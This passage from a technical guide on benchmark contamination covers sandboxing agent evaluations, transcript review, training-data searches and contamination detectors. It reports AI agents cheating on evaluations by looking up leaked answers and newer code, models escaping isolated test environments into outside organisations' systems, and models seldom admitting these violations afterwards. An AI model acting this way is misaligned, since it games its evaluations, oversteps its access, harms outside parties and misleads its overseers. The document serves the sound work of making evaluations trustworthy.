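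Other tests need a partial connection. CAISI found that agents working on hacking challenges had good reasons to go online, such as reading documentation or using a database of factored numbers. It now allows them to install packages and visit approved sites. If the restrictions are too tight, a safety test may underestimate what the model could do for a malicious user, who would have full internet access. However, o3 used package installation to obtain newer code. An evaluator can prevent this by providing a copy of the package library that predates the fix.

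A browsing test cannot simply run offline, because it measures how well a model finds information on the web. Evaluators can block pages known to reproduce the benchmark. This leaves the rest of the web available, but a blocklist is never complete. Anthropic had to extend its list after finding new BrowseComp leaks. Blocking whole sites catches more copies but may remove useful pages.

Evaluators can also replace the web with a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus to test search agents, with one tool for searching the collection and another for opening documents. Every model then searches the same material, and the evaluator can check it for leaks once instead of after every run. But a score on a fixed collection is weaker evidence of how an agent copes with the live web, where pages change and a search returns far more irrelevant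 results.

A curated collection can still contain the answers. Valyu, a commercial agent, appears to search restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when they tested it on 100 MedQA questions, but the leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The evaluator therefore has to compare the collection with the benchmark's sources.

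Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. A later review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Evaluators should monitor the network from outside the environment, because a model that gets out may also be able to alter the records kept inside it.

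The prompt should state which sources the agent may use. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade looking up any additional details of a vulnerability, although the agency considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. The new rules allow the download but forbid looking up analyses or attack code. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because they work only if the system under test follows them. The instructions still give reviewers a clear standard for judging the transcript.

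### Reviewing transcripts

After the run, the evaluator reads transcripts to check what the agents did. A small sample can easily miss rare leaks. If 0.3% of attempts contain a looked-up answer, a random sample of 100 transcripts will miss all of them about 74% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰). Reading all the transcripts in a run of 500, at ten minutes each, would take more than 80 hours. The evaluator can save time by starting with the successful attempts, because only those can inflate the score.

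A simple text search is an easy first check for leaked answers. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that writes simulations with help from a web-searching agent, compared everything the agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten tokens in 50 tasks. This method works for long pieces of code, but it would miss a reworded solution or an answer of only a few words.

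Language models can review the rest. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that works as follows:

1. Several reviewer models receive the transcript, the score and the intended solution.
2. They also receive a list of forbidden behaviours for that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count.
3. Each reviewer reports any violation, points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10.
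4. The system averages the ratings and flags cases that score 5 or more.
5. People check the flagged successes.

CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, then refined their instructions as people rejected false alarms. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them noticeably more reliable. Such reviewers still miss cases. When Wang and colleagues compared their leak detector with human judgments on one benchmark, it caught 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

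Asking a model whether it broke the rules is not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the violation either, so a reviewer has to examine the commands they ran and the pages they retrieved. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and warns that this delays the results.

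The people who read the transcripts should not write later prompts. If they do, the evaluator has to count the review as a use of the evaluation set.

### Rescoring affected problems

When the reviewer confirms a leak, the evaluator can mark the attempt as a failure, exclude the problem, or close the leak and run the problem again. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 problems, but ten of those 60 passes used leaked answers. Marking the ten as failures gives a score of 50%. Excluding them gives 50 out of 90, or 56%. If the evaluator reruns them and the agent passes six, the score is also 56%.

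Marking attempts as failures requires no new runs and discourages rule-breaking, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the problems honestly. In Anthropic's multi-agent BrowseComp run, treating all 11 flagged problems as failures would have given a score of about 85.9%, compared with 86.57% after the rerun. Excluding the problems also requires no new runs, but different models' scores may then be based on different problems. Rerunning gives the best estimate of ability, provided the evaluator has closed the leak, but it takes more computing time and the evaluator has to review the new transcripts.

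If many problems leak, as in SWE-Bench-Pro, she should clean the whole benchmark and rerun every model on it. Correcting only the attempts a reviewer caught would favour models whose lookups were harder to detect. For the same reason, all the models in a comparison should get the same level of review. As with other repairs, she should settle the rule in advance and report the scores before and after the correction.

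## Searching the training data for test problems

Even without tools or a network connection, a model can reproduce an answer from its training data. The most direct check is to search that data for the evaluation problems. Developers can do this for their own models, and anyone can do it for the few models whose training data is public. Outsiders have to test other models indirectly.

### Matching runs of words

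The standard search looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words that appear in both a problem and a training document. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. The procedure is:

1. Normalise both texts in the same way, by putting everything in lower case, deleting punctuation and reducing all spacing to single spaces.
2. List every n-gram in each evaluation problem and store the list in an index.
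3. Move a window of n words through each training document and look up its contents in the index.
4. For each document that matches a problem, record what share of the problem's n-grams it contains.
5. Flag pairs above a threshold chosen in advance, and read a sample of them.
6. If training has not begun, remove the flagged documents. If it has finished, score the model separately on the exposed problems and the clean ones.

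A test problem might read, "A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres every minute. How many minutes does the pump take to empty the tank?" This problem has 25 words after normalisation, so it contains 13 different 13-grams (25 − 13 + 1) and 18 different 8-grams.

| Text in the training data | Matching 13-grams | Matching 8-grams |
|---|---|---|
| The same problem in capitals, with extra line breaks | 13 of 13 | 18 of 18 |
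| The problem with "each minute" in place of "every minute" | 0 of 13 | 10 of 18 |
| "How long will it take to drain a 240-litre tank if water leaves it at 15 litres per minute?" | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |

Changing one word defeats the 13-gram search because "every" is the thirteenth of 25 words, so all the 13-grams contain it. Matching 8-grams finds that version but not the rephrased question, which has the same answer and shares no run of more than two words with the original. Problems of fewer than 13 words have no 13-grams, so the evaluator has to match them whole or use shorter runs.

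Shorter runs produce more false matches, because unrelated problems often share stock phrases. Before training, a false match leads the developer to remove a useful document. After training, it puts a clean problem in the exposed group, which makes any difference between the two groups look smaller.

### A careful filter and what it missed

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight reasoning model, to give shorter solutions, and wanted to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on problems absent from the fine-tuning data. One evaluation set had already passed a check for matching dataset identifiers and normalised text, but a further check for shared 8-grams and shared openings found overlaps in 35 of its 2,310 problems. The same check removed 3 of 1,279 problems from a harder set and 427 of 6,016 from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU.

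Most of the overlaps were near copies of mathematics problems used in training, or MMLU-Pro questions that derive from MMLU. Lorup's training pool included 3,000 MMLU test questions, and a check by benchmark name would have missed their overlap with MMLU-Pro.

The filtering probably also removed some new problems. AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 30 problems a year, but only 23 from 2026 remained after Lorup removed duplicates and 13-gram matches. The fine-tuning problems came from older collections, so they are very unlikely to have included the missing seven. A likely cause is that many AIME problems end by asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms, and older contest problems use nearly the same words. An evaluator can avoid such losses by deleting stock phrases before matching, or by ignoring n-grams that occur in many different problems.

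Lorup's check covers only the fine-tuning data, because Qwen3.5-9B's original training data is not public. The original model scored 82.2% and the shorter-reasoning one 82.0%. Both had the same earlier exposure, so the missing check matters little for comparing them, but both scores could be too high as estimates of performance on new problems. The 498 development problems had only the weaker check by identifier and normalised text, so near copies may remain among them.

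### Searching by meaning

A developer can search for contamination and find none even when there is a lot of it. OpenAI at first reported none for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts a later test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the newer ones. The newer problems may be harder, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

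Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that standard filters miss rephrased test problems and that training on those problems raises a model's score on the originals. They also found rephrased benchmark problems in widely used training collections. They did not examine whether training on rephrased problems helped on other problems from the same benchmark.

To find rephrased problems, researchers compare embeddings, as Pei and colleagues did with their calibration and evaluation prompts. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two texts can have a high similarity only because they share a topic, so researchers then use a language model to check whether the most similar pairs contain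 the same problem.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive search of this kind. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total, in about two days on eight high-end processors. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they selected up to 100 of the most similar examples from each training dataset. They used one language model to judge the pairs and a stronger one to recheck those it flagged.

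A training example counted as a "semantic duplicate" if it set the same task as the test problem, set a more general task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. By this standard, every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the harder CodeForces problems. Embedding similarity alone would not have identified duplicates reliably, since only 60–85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

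Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had found. Matching 13-grams removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the tested filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

Researchers found that the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that the Olmo team used to evaluate the model. The team has since fixed the error.

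### How false alarms accumulate

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 examples they labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one task was a subset of the other. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Because of the misses, they describe their figures as lower bounds. But false alarms can inflate a count of problems with "at least one" duplicate. At an error rate of 5.5%, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would get at least one false flag 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). The second judge presumably removed many of these flags, but even if it reduced the error rate to 0.5%, 39% of such problems would still have at least one.

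This objection does not undermine the MBPP result, because about 40% of the pairs in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. For CodeForces, a more cautious figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose most similar training example was a duplicate. The true share is probably between 28.4% and 75.9%.

The definition of a duplicate matters too. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is code that does that. Programming courses have used this exercise for years, so a large collection of code will almost certainly contain it. Such an overlap matters only if the score is meant to show that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

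Anyone using a model as a judge should measure its errors on hand-labelled pairs, including pairs that are similar but not duplicates, and report how many candidates the model examined per problem.

### From overlap to an effect on the score

To estimate how much exposure inflates scores, the evaluator compares the model's scores on exposed and clean problems. Counting the exposed problems isn't enough, because the model may have retained nothing useful from a problem that appeared once among trillions of words, or may be able to solve it without having seen it.

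Suppose a search flags 100 of 500 problems. The model solves 75 of the flagged problems and 240 of the 400 clean ones, so it scores 63% overall and 60% on the clean subset. The three-point difference is a first estimate of how much contamination inflates the overall score. The gap between the flagged and clean problems is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25.

Some of that gap may arise because the flagged problems are easier. Easy, popular problems are more likely to have copies, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems had duplicates more often. The evaluator can check for this by testing a model of similar ability that did not train on the flagged documents. If that model scores 70% on the flagged problems and 60% on the others, difficulty probably explains about ten of the 15 points. Since a fifth of the problems are flagged, the other five points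 add only one point to the overall score.

The result also depends on how the search defines overlap. ConTAM, a method that Aaditya Singh and colleagues published in 2024, rates overlap measures by the gain they predict. Suppose a looser threshold flags 300 of the same 500 problems, and the model solves 190 of those and 125 of the other 200. The search now finds three times as much overlap, but the clean score is 62.5%, so the predicted gain falls from three points to half a point. The looser threshold mostly added problems where the model had no advantage.

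An evaluator who tries many thresholds and reports the largest gain will overestimate the inflation, so she should choose the threshold on half of the problems and estimate the gain on the other half.

### When clean problems gain as well

These estimates assume that exposure to some problems does not help with the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by splitting benchmarks in half and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on one half. The training data contained either exact copies or rewritten versions of the problems, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows percentage accuracy on the half used in training ("seen") and the other half ("unseen"). Ranges cover different ways of rewriting the problems.

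| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: seen | Exact copies: unseen | Rewritten: seen | Rewritten: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

After training on exact copies, scores on the two halves of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, differed by 0.6 points. An evaluator comparing the halves might conclude that exposure had hardly mattered, although scores on both had risen by more than 21 points. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, so the comparison would have revealed most of the effect. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test set.

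The model improved as much on unseen MuSR puzzles as on seen ones, so it probably learned how to handle this kind of puzzle rather than the answers to particular ones, which is distributional contamination in Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy. Training on similar but non-duplicate texts from the Olmo 3 data gave little or no gain on MuSR, so a shared topic was not enough to produce the improvement. However, the worked solutions may account for part of it, because a better teacher model produced larger gains.

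Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect shallow generalisation, meaning that it reaches the rest of the benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't reach related benchmarks is weaker. Accuracy on TrueDetective, the related benchmark for MuSR, stayed at about 28%, but guessing would give about 24%, so the test was almost too hard to reveal an improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real gain in programming.

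The researchers also tested a level of contamination they considered realistic. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They applied that rate to 125 MuSR puzzles by putting 500 rewritten versions into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen puzzles than versions trained without the rewritten puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

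This dose was probably too high for MuSR. The rate comes from MBPP's routine Python exercises, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a benchmark's problems are as common in the training data as MBPP's.

### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, outside researchers found rephrased test questions in the published training data of Soofi S, an open model for German and English that a German consortium built with government funding. The consortium gives its own account in its revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

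One of the training datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, in both languages. Developers commonly treat training portions as fair to use. QA-base also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that has no training portion. The consortium's software selected data by label, and GPQA's entire evaluation set is labeled "train" by default on Hugging Face. The same error let in questions from TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

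The problem had not been visible in the training records. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the second training phase. During that phase, the score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Other scores rose by similar amounts, HumanEval by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that monitoring scores during training does not protect against contamination.

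Measuring how much of the 11-point rise came from the paraphrased questions would require training a second model without them. A rough comparison is possible with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The original report put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of it on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), but the lead is only 0.6 points on the English average without GPQA. That difference suggests the GPQA score was substantially inflated. However, Soofi S also leads by 7.5 points in English mathematics, where the consortium found no contamination, and because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, the lead there has a margin of error of up to nine or ten points either way.

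The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models, which left the other reported rankings unchanged. It also withdrew the results for a group of "held-out" benchmarks that included GPQA. It published a corrected version of QA-base and described the incident on the dataset's page. The Decoder reports that Ellamind confirmed the model's results on private test data, but Ellamind is one of the consortium's partners, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence.

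To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks every dataset against a list of genuine training portions and searches the final training data for n-grams from its evaluation problems. The list would have kept out the GPQA questions, but the n-gram search probably would have missed them because they were paraphrased and some were also in German.

Even with the GPQA questions removed, the rest of QA-base may inflate other scores. It still contains paraphrased practice questions for many standard benchmarks, and the MuSR results suggest that such practice can help with test questions the model has never seen. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 use similar data, so comparisons with them may be fairer than comparisons with models that had no such practice. On code, Soofi S narrowly beats Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval (73.8% to 72.2%) and MBPP (70.2% to 67.5%) but loses on LBPP (31.0% to 38.1%), a benchmark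 designed with contamination in mind. Soofi S may be more familiar with the two older benchmarks, or the models may be good at different kinds of programming.

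## Testing a model whose training data is closed

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data was undisclosed for all ten of the highest-ranked models on one leaderboard. The signs of exposure that an outsider can look for in such a model's behaviour depend on what she can measure.

| What the evaluator needs | Method | Sign of exposure | Main assumption |
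|---|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | Completion and guessing probes | The model produces wording that the prompt did not contain | Training left a memory that a prompt can bring out |
| Probabilities of a supplied text | Likelihood scores | The text contains few words the model finds unlikely | Seen text gets higher probabilities than similar unseen text |
| Probabilities of a supplied text | Order test | The published order is more probable than shuffled orders | The order is arbitrary, and the model trained on the problems in that order |
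| Probabilities of a supplied text | CoDeC | An example from the same benchmark lowers the model's confidence | Examples help mainly with unfamiliar material |
| Probabilities, plus matched unseen problems | Dataset inference | The suspect problems look more familiar than the unseen ones | Both sets come from the same source |
| The model's weights | Probes of internal activity | A classifier can tell suspect problems from unseen ones | The two sets do not differ as text |

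An evaluator can get these probabilities from any model she runs on her own computers. Many commercial services return only the reply, so with those she can use only the first row.

### Likelihood scores

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so the simplest test of whether a text was in the training data is its average log-probability. But a text can also have a high average because it is easy to predict.

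Min-K% Prob, a method from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looks only at the least likely tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, while a text from the training data should contain fewer. The evaluator records the log-probability of every token, selects the k% with the lowest values, and averages them:

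Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the E selected tokens. Shi and colleagues used k = 20. In a text of ten tokens, that selects two. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is −3.45, and if they are 0.20 and 0.25, it is −1.50. The second text is more likely to come from the training data, but the evaluator needs examples of seen and unseen texts to decide where to put the threshold.

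Researchers usually rate such detectors by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 50%. On WikiMIA, a test set of 394 old and 394 recent Wikipedia pages about events, Min-K% Prob had a mean AUC of 72% across five models, compared with 67% for the plain average.

Several variants are designed to remove more of the effect of easy text. Min-K%++ first normalises the tokens' log-probabilities, according to *Gap-K%* (2026). Others compare the text's probability with its probability under a second model, with the probability of a version with some words swapped, or with how far a compression program can shrink the text.

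More recent results are weaker. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++ had average AUCs across five open models of 56% to 62% on original texts and 53% to 58% on paraphrases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that the right threshold can vary with model family and tokenization.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

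A benchmark is usually published as a file with the problems in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model that trained on the file might, because it may have learned which problem follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) turned this difference into a statistical test.

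In the simplest version, the evaluator joins the problems into one text and records its log-probability, first in the published order and then in m random orders. If b of the random orders score at least as high as the published one, then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If three of 99 shuffles score at least as high as the published order, p is 0.04. If the model has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 orders. An evaluator who reports contamination only when p is 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly report it in at most 5% of clean cases, whatever the model, whereas the likelihood scores have no guaranteed limit on false positives.

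This version needs many shuffles to produce a very small p, and a model may favour some orders for other reasons, such as having similar problems next to each other. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the file into r shards, or blocks of neighbouring problems, and shuffle only within each shard. For each shard, the evaluator calculates

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders).

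Without exposure, s should average about zero. She tests this with a one-sided t-test, where t is the mean of s divided by its standard error. Suppose a benchmark has 60 problems in six shards of ten:

| Shard | Published order | Average of shuffled orders | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −812.4 | −815.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | −790.1 | −791.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −845.7 | −845.0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −801.9 | −805.3 | 3.4 |
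| 5 | −828.6 | −830.5 | 1.9 |
| 6 | −779.2 | −780.0 | 0.8 |

The mean of s is 1.53 and its standard deviation is 1.44, so t = 1.53/(1.44/√6) = 2.6. With six shards, p is about 0.024, which is significant at the 5% level. A real test should use more shards, because the t-test is only approximate with so few. Oren and colleagues got the best detection with 10 to 20 shards on sets of 1,000 problems, and using more than about 25 shuffles per shard helped little.

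The conclusion would change if this were one of 20 benchmarks the evaluator had tested. A clean model would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 in 64% of such audits (1 − 0.95²⁰). Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 20 to correct for this gives 0.0025, well below the p-value of 0.024.

To measure how often the test detects real contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, with p below one in a billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, they found that the limit of reliable detection was about four copies.

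Oren and colleagues then tested existing models and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral-7B on Arc-Easy, a set of school science questions. Across about 30 tests of clean models, the chance of getting at least one value that low is about 3%, so they treated the result as borderline.

The guarantee holds only if the problems are in arbitrary order. A file that groups problems by topic or numbers them in sequence can produce a false alarm, and Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's test files were unsuitable for such reasons. They checked for this by running the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. They also urged benchmark builders to shuffle their problems before publication and to say so. The test cannot detect paraphrased problems, or problems that reached the training data one at a time. It would probably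 also fail if a developer shuffled the file before training.

### Completion and guessing probes

An evaluator who can see only the model's replies can give it the first half of a problem and compare its continuation with the real second half. An exact match of several sentences is strong evidence of exposure, as with the run of MMLU questions that the Baidu model wrote out. A match of a few words may just be a good guess. Failure to continue the text is only weak evidence against exposure, because Fu and colleagues found that models usually need to see text repeatedly before they can reproduce it word for word. Recall is also more likely with larger models and longer prompts.

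The evaluator can make the task easier by masking only one detail, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and prompting the model to supply it. A model trained on the subject could produce the right answer without having seen the question, but there are usually many plausible wrong options, so an exact match with one is stronger evidence that the model has seen the question. The evaluator can also name the benchmark and prompt the model for an example from it.

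Another probe is a quiz in which the model picks the original wording of a problem from a list that includes paraphrases. With four choices, guessing gives 25 correct answers out of 100 on average, and 33 or more would be significant at the 5% level. The model might also pick the original because it sounds more natural than a machine-written paraphrase. Running the same quiz on problems written after the model's training would show how often that happens. A single correct choice can be luck, so the quiz is better suited to testing a whole benchmark than one problem.

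Dong and colleagues, whose method Fu and colleagues review, instead sample many answers to the same problem and treat unusually similar answers as a sign of memorisation. The method can produce false alarms on multiple-choice tests, where answers have little room to vary.

### Measuring the effect of an example

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, tests whether the model still has something to learn from a benchmark's own problems. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) present it in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. An example from an unfamiliar benchmark usually helps the model predict the next problem, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows these, the example adds little and may disrupt what it has memorised. The procedure is:

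1. Calculate the model's average log-probability for the tokens of a problem x.
2. Put another problem from the same benchmark in front of x, and calculate the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for every problem. The contamination score is the share of problems for which Δ(x) is below zero.

If the example lowers the model's confidence on 170 of 200 problems, the score is 85%. Later researchers took from the paper the guideline that a score above 80% indicates strong contamination, one below 60% indicates none, and anything in between is inconclusive. About 100 problems are enough for a stable score.

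Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. They compared datasets from each model's training data with datasets published after its training ended. CoDeC had an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. They calculated this AUC from scores for whole datasets, so it does not measure how well CoDeC can identify single problems.

### When a detector finds a difference in date

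High AUCs can be misleading if the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. All the unseen pages in WikiMIA describe events from 2023 or later, while the seen pages date from before 2017. A classifier can separate the two groups by looking for recent names and topics, without using the language model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites an experiment in which such a "blind" classifier did well on several widely used test sets, including WikiMIA.

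Braun also points to a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Its AUC was 69.8% on WikiMIA, but only 54.0% and 51.9% on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with one or two copies of test sets. In those tests, the seen and unseen problems came from the same datasets. The models and the amounts of exposure also differed, so not all of the drop is due to dates, but WikiMIA's date split cannot show how much of the 69.8% came from memory.

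Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran into the same problem in their own experiments. They first drew seen and unseen texts from different collections, and a classifier given only the text separated them with an AUC of 95%. When they instead split one collection at random and trained models on one half, the classifier's AUC fell to between 48% and 54%.

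Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and sorted the assumptions behind the methods into eight categories. They tested three of these assumptions on data that models had seen in pretraining, and the detectors performed about as well as guessing. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned what such text is generally like without memorising individual examples. In earlier work that Braun cites, detectors also did barely better than chance at separating training and test documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, for models with up to 12 billion parameters.

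To fix this, Braun requires that nobody be able to distinguish the two sets by their text alone. The surest way is to split one pool of problems at random before training, which only someone who controls the training can do. A carefully matched new set or a held-out part of the same collection can nearly meet this requirement, but most benchmarks have neither.

Meeting this requirement removes false successes, but a detector that meets it can still miss contamination. Braun's own method found no contamination in any of its tests, even in models that researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in a correction he had applied.

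### Why CoDeC's results disagree

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models, in cases where they knew what was in the training data. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. According to the study's tables, answering "not trained" every time would have been right about 220 times, even though it would never find contamination. The 60% is therefore little evidence that the methods can detect contamination.

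Dataset inference combines several likelihood scores and adds up weak evidence over many problems. The evaluator uses half the data to learn how to weigh the scores and the other half to test whether they show more sign of exposure for the suspect problems than for matched unseen ones. With closely matched parts of the Pile, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. On OLMo 2, an open model, it wrongly indicated that the developers had trained on the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. These errors probably arose because the training and test portions of the benchmarks differ in difficulty or wording.

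The second form, post-hoc dataset inference, uses substitutes written by a language model instead of unseen problems. It was right in only 12 of 32 cases on the Pile data, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. When the generator was trained on almost all the data, the method was right in 23.

CoDeC was right in 16 of 32 cases on the same data. It flagged every portion as training data, so it was right about the training portions and wrong about the test portions. This is compatible with an AUC of 99.9% because the two studies compared different things. Zawalski and colleagues compared familiar kinds of text with newer and often quite different datasets, while Zarzecki and colleagues compared two portions of the same dataset. Training a model on one portion also makes the style of the other familiar to it, so both get high scores.

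After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, its score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. They say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since closely related data can also raise the score.

CoDeC does more than detect dates, however. In another experiment, its score for a dataset rose above 90% after researchers trained a model on that dataset. The text did not change, so only the training can explain the rise. But this training was concentrated on one dataset, which makes it much easier to detect than a few copies among trillions of words.

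CoDeC is therefore most useful for finding what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. If one model scores much higher than similar models on the same benchmark, the evaluator has reason to investigate its training, but not to conclude that it saw the test problems. Comparing models also needs care, because scores fell as the models got larger among the OLMo 2 models Zarzecki and colleagues tested.

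They also applied the methods to commercial model families with undisclosed training data. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training portion for every family except Google's Gemma 3, so they inferred that Google had probably not trained on it. This evidence is weak because dataset inference missed known training on MedQA in all seven medical models they tested.

### How much a negative result is worth

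A detector may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab and colleagues give a way to estimate which exposures a test could have found. Let α be the share of problems the model saw in training. Let e be the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen problems, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the number of problems needed is about

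m = (2.49/(αe))².

A detector with an AUC of 60%, typical of the likelihood scores above, has an e of about 0.36 if its scores follow normal distributions. With this detector, an evaluator would need about 50 problems to detect exposure reliably if the model had seen all of them, and almost 4,800 if it had seen a tenth of them. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the detector would reliably reveal exposure only if the model had seen at least 31% of them.

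These figures assume a large supply of matched unseen problems. They can also be too low for small tests. In nine cases where Shihab and colleagues checked the formula, its estimates were 54% to 86% of the number of problems needed. Simulating the whole test in advance worked better.

The kind of exposure also matters. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions and compared it with one trained without them. Exact copies raised e by about 1.0, paraphrases by 0.7 and copies with shuffled words by 0.4. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect, so a test designed to find exact copies can miss a leaked answer key.

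To calculate e, the evaluator needs problems that she knows the model saw and matched problems that she knows it didn't. For a closed model, she usually has neither, but she can still calculate α for several plausible values of e and report the range. Reporting "no evidence of contamination, but the test would probably have missed exposure of fewer than 150 of the 500 problems" is much more useful than reporting only "no evidence of contamination". *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that auditors also record the kind of contamination they looked for, the access they had, the audit's false-alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training.

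### Reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning are harder to test. Their developers may train them on worked solutions that nobody outside the company has seen, so the evaluator can't check the probability the model assigns to that text.

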